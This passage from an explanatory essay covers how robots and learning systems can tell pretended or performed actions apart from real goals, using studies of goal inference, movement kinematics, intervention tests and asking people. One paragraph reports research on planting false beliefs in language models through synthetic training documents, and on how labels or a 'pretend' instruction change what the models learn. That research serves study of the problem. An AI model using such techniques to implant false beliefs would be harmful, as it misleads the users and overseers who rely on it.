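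In one test, 12 people guided a robot arm that was carrying a cup of coffee. When they were told to keep it away from a laptop, which the robot's model included, the robot inferred the correct goal with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they were told to keep it away from their own bodies, which the model didn't include, the robot's confidence was low for every goal. In a separate study of 12 people, the method reduced unwanted learning when people physically corrected the robot for reasons it couldn't represent.

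However, when people started from a different position, some routes that avoided their bodies also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop. A pretend sip causes the same problem, because thirst explains it very well. Bobu and colleagues warn that this happens more often as the list of possible goals grows, since one of them will usually fit. Their method also can't tell whether the robot is missing a goal or has the wrong model of how people act.

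*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) similarly adjusts how much a learner trusts each piece of feedback when it may be biased. Both methods can limit the damage from behavior that looks odd, but they are less helpful against a convincing performance because it looks normal.

### Labels

The most direct remedy is to record, along with each demonstration, whether it was a performance. A company that pays people to film chores knows which chores it assigned and could label them in the data. A learner could then treat those clips as performances without guessing from the person's movements.

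A label only helps if the learner uses it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each false training document, saying that someone had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. Neither version did much to stop models from believing plausible claims, although the models easily recognized the documents as false when asked. Both did reduce belief in wildly implausible claims.

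The researchers got much better results by training models on chats that first identified the claims as false and then instructed the model to "pretend as if these facts are true". When they removed the instruction after training, the models no longer treated the claims as true. Chats that only marked the claims as false didn't have this effect when the claims were plausible, so the chat format alone can't explain it. But the same instruction worked less completely with documents, which suggests that the format also matters. Slocum and colleagues think the model may store the claims as part of a role. Like inoculation prompting, the instruction to pretend changes what the model learns from the training text.

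These results come from language models, and a program that infers goals with Bayes' rule could be designed to follow labels. It would still need people to label their recordings honestly, and a family that stages a quarrel and posts it as hidden-camera footage has a reason to lie. A label such as "staged" also doesn't show what the person wants, since the man who films himself washing dishes for $80 may need clean dishes too.

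### How this person usually moves

A slurp is a sign of play only if the father slurps more often when pretending to drink than when really drinking. If he slurps half the time in both cases, hearing a slurp leaves the robot's belief that he is thirsty at 84% instead of lowering it to 42%. The robot therefore needs to know how he normally drinks.

People seem to make this kind of adjustment. In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger found that people quickly learn someone's quirks of movement and discount them when inferring goals. How readily people saw a purpose in extra movement also depended on how efficient the movement was for that person, not in general. Discounting quirks in this way would help a robot infer the goals of a woman who always takes a certain route out of habit. But a robot that first meets someone during a performance might mistake the performance for their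 normal behavior.

General differences between real and pretend movements could help a robot recognize when a stranger is pretending. People reaching for an object normally open their hand wider than the object before closing it, according to *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*. *How Vision Affects Kinematic Properties of Pantomimed Prehension Movements* reports that people who pretended to grasp something had a lower peak wrist speed and mostly opened their hands less. But mothers moved faster when they pretended to eat than when they really ate, so a robot can't treat slow movement as a general sign of pretending.

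Skilled performers can also fake these cues. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* cites a study by Cavina-Pratesi and colleagues in which magicians' pretend grasps looked far more like real ones than other people's did, but only when the magicians could see the object. Movement cues should therefore be more useful for recognizing pretense in a parent at play, who isn't trying to hide it, than in someone who has practiced deceiving an audience.

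### When nobody is watching

Performing and showing depend on an audience, so a learner could compare what someone does around others with what they do alone. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, people who were showing something to an observer took detours that people without an observer hardly ever took. If a cook washes their hands twice only when a beginner is in the kitchen, the second wash is probably for the beginner.

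*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a theoretical case for such comparisons, noting that researchers may be able to identify what people want by observing how their behavior changes in different environments. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that adding environments doesn't help if people's rationality is unknown. A man who refuses cake at a party and eats it at home may have been performing restraint at the party, or he may only want cake when he is lonely. The comparison reveals his desire for cake only if we assume that company doesn't change that desire.

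It also wouldn't reveal all pretending, since a child can hold a pretend tea party alone. And it would seriously intrude on people's privacy, because the robot would have to record them when they most expect privacy. The robot could ask for permission, but people who know it is recording them may perform for it, as some players did when they thought they were training an AI.

### What happens next

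Later events can show what an earlier act was for, as when the actor keeps drinking from an empty glass. Recognizers designed for deceptive agents also rely on later events.

Watching for longer may not be enough. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail, while a machine sees only the choices. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. To the user, it then seems to succeed 70% of the time. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option does succeed 70% of the time, so the machine can't tell the two apart however long it watches.

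The machine can sometimes tell a biased user from an unbiased one by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option. A user with strong confirmation bias, who is already confident in the option and reads failures as successes, keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues proved that this test can identify confirmation bias when the user starts out confident enough. The test can fail for other biases. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success sees a run of failures just as an unbiased user does.

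This research is about bias, so it supports a test for pretending only by analogy. A robot could put a little real water in the father's cup and see whether he keeps sipping after it is gone. That would be harmless, but withholding water from someone to find out how much they want it would not be. A polite guest might also drink whatever the robot brings, which would mislead the robot. A learner watching recorded video can't intervene or see what happens after the clip ends.

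### Asking

A direct question can give the robot information that the movement lacks. The calculations above suggest that asking is often worthwhile, but they use assumed values for the burden of asking and the honesty of the answer. They aren't evidence that people would tolerate a robot that asks about every odd sip, or that they would answer it accurately.

Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons not to treat people's accounts of themselves as final. What people say about their own values can depend on the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. These problems matter more for a question about someone's deepest preferences than for one about a glass of water. A person who is deceiving the robot can also lie.

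Asking for another demonstration may not help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a learner that chooses the situations in which an expert demonstrates a task. If the expert acts on a reward function slightly different from the true one, the learner infers the expert's version and ends up performing about as well as the expert. That is fine when the two rewards are close, as the paper assumes, but at the tea party they aren't. More demonstrations would teach the robot how the father plays the game, but not whether he is thirsty.

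### Wanting tea and knowing how to pour it

A robot doesn't always need to know whether someone is thirsty. Skalse and Abate point out that when engineers use inverse reinforcement learning to copy a skill, the inferred preferences only have to help the robot copy it, even if they don't match the person's true intentions. Accuracy is necessary when the aim is to understand what the person wants.

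The robot should therefore treat the father's performance as poor evidence that he wants tea, but as much better evidence of how people pour and drink it, which a child could also learn from the game.

A performance can also mislead a learner about method. Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2016), in *Are We Real When We Fake?*, asked 15 people to grasp, or pretend to grasp, a light object and a heavy one. A classifier could identify the weight from the pretend movements, though less well than from the real ones. Pretend grasps therefore keep only some of the detail a robot might need. A robot that copied the small hand opening seen in many pretend grasps might knock over a real cup.

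How much a performance shows about doing the real task depends on the performance. The paid worker has to handle real towels, so the folding should be nearly as informative as ordinary folding. The father with an empty teapot doesn't have to support the weight of the tea or stop before the cup overflows. A magician who pretends to take a coin gives misleading evidence about where the coin is, but the movement looks so real that it may teach a learner more about picking up a coin than most people's miming would.
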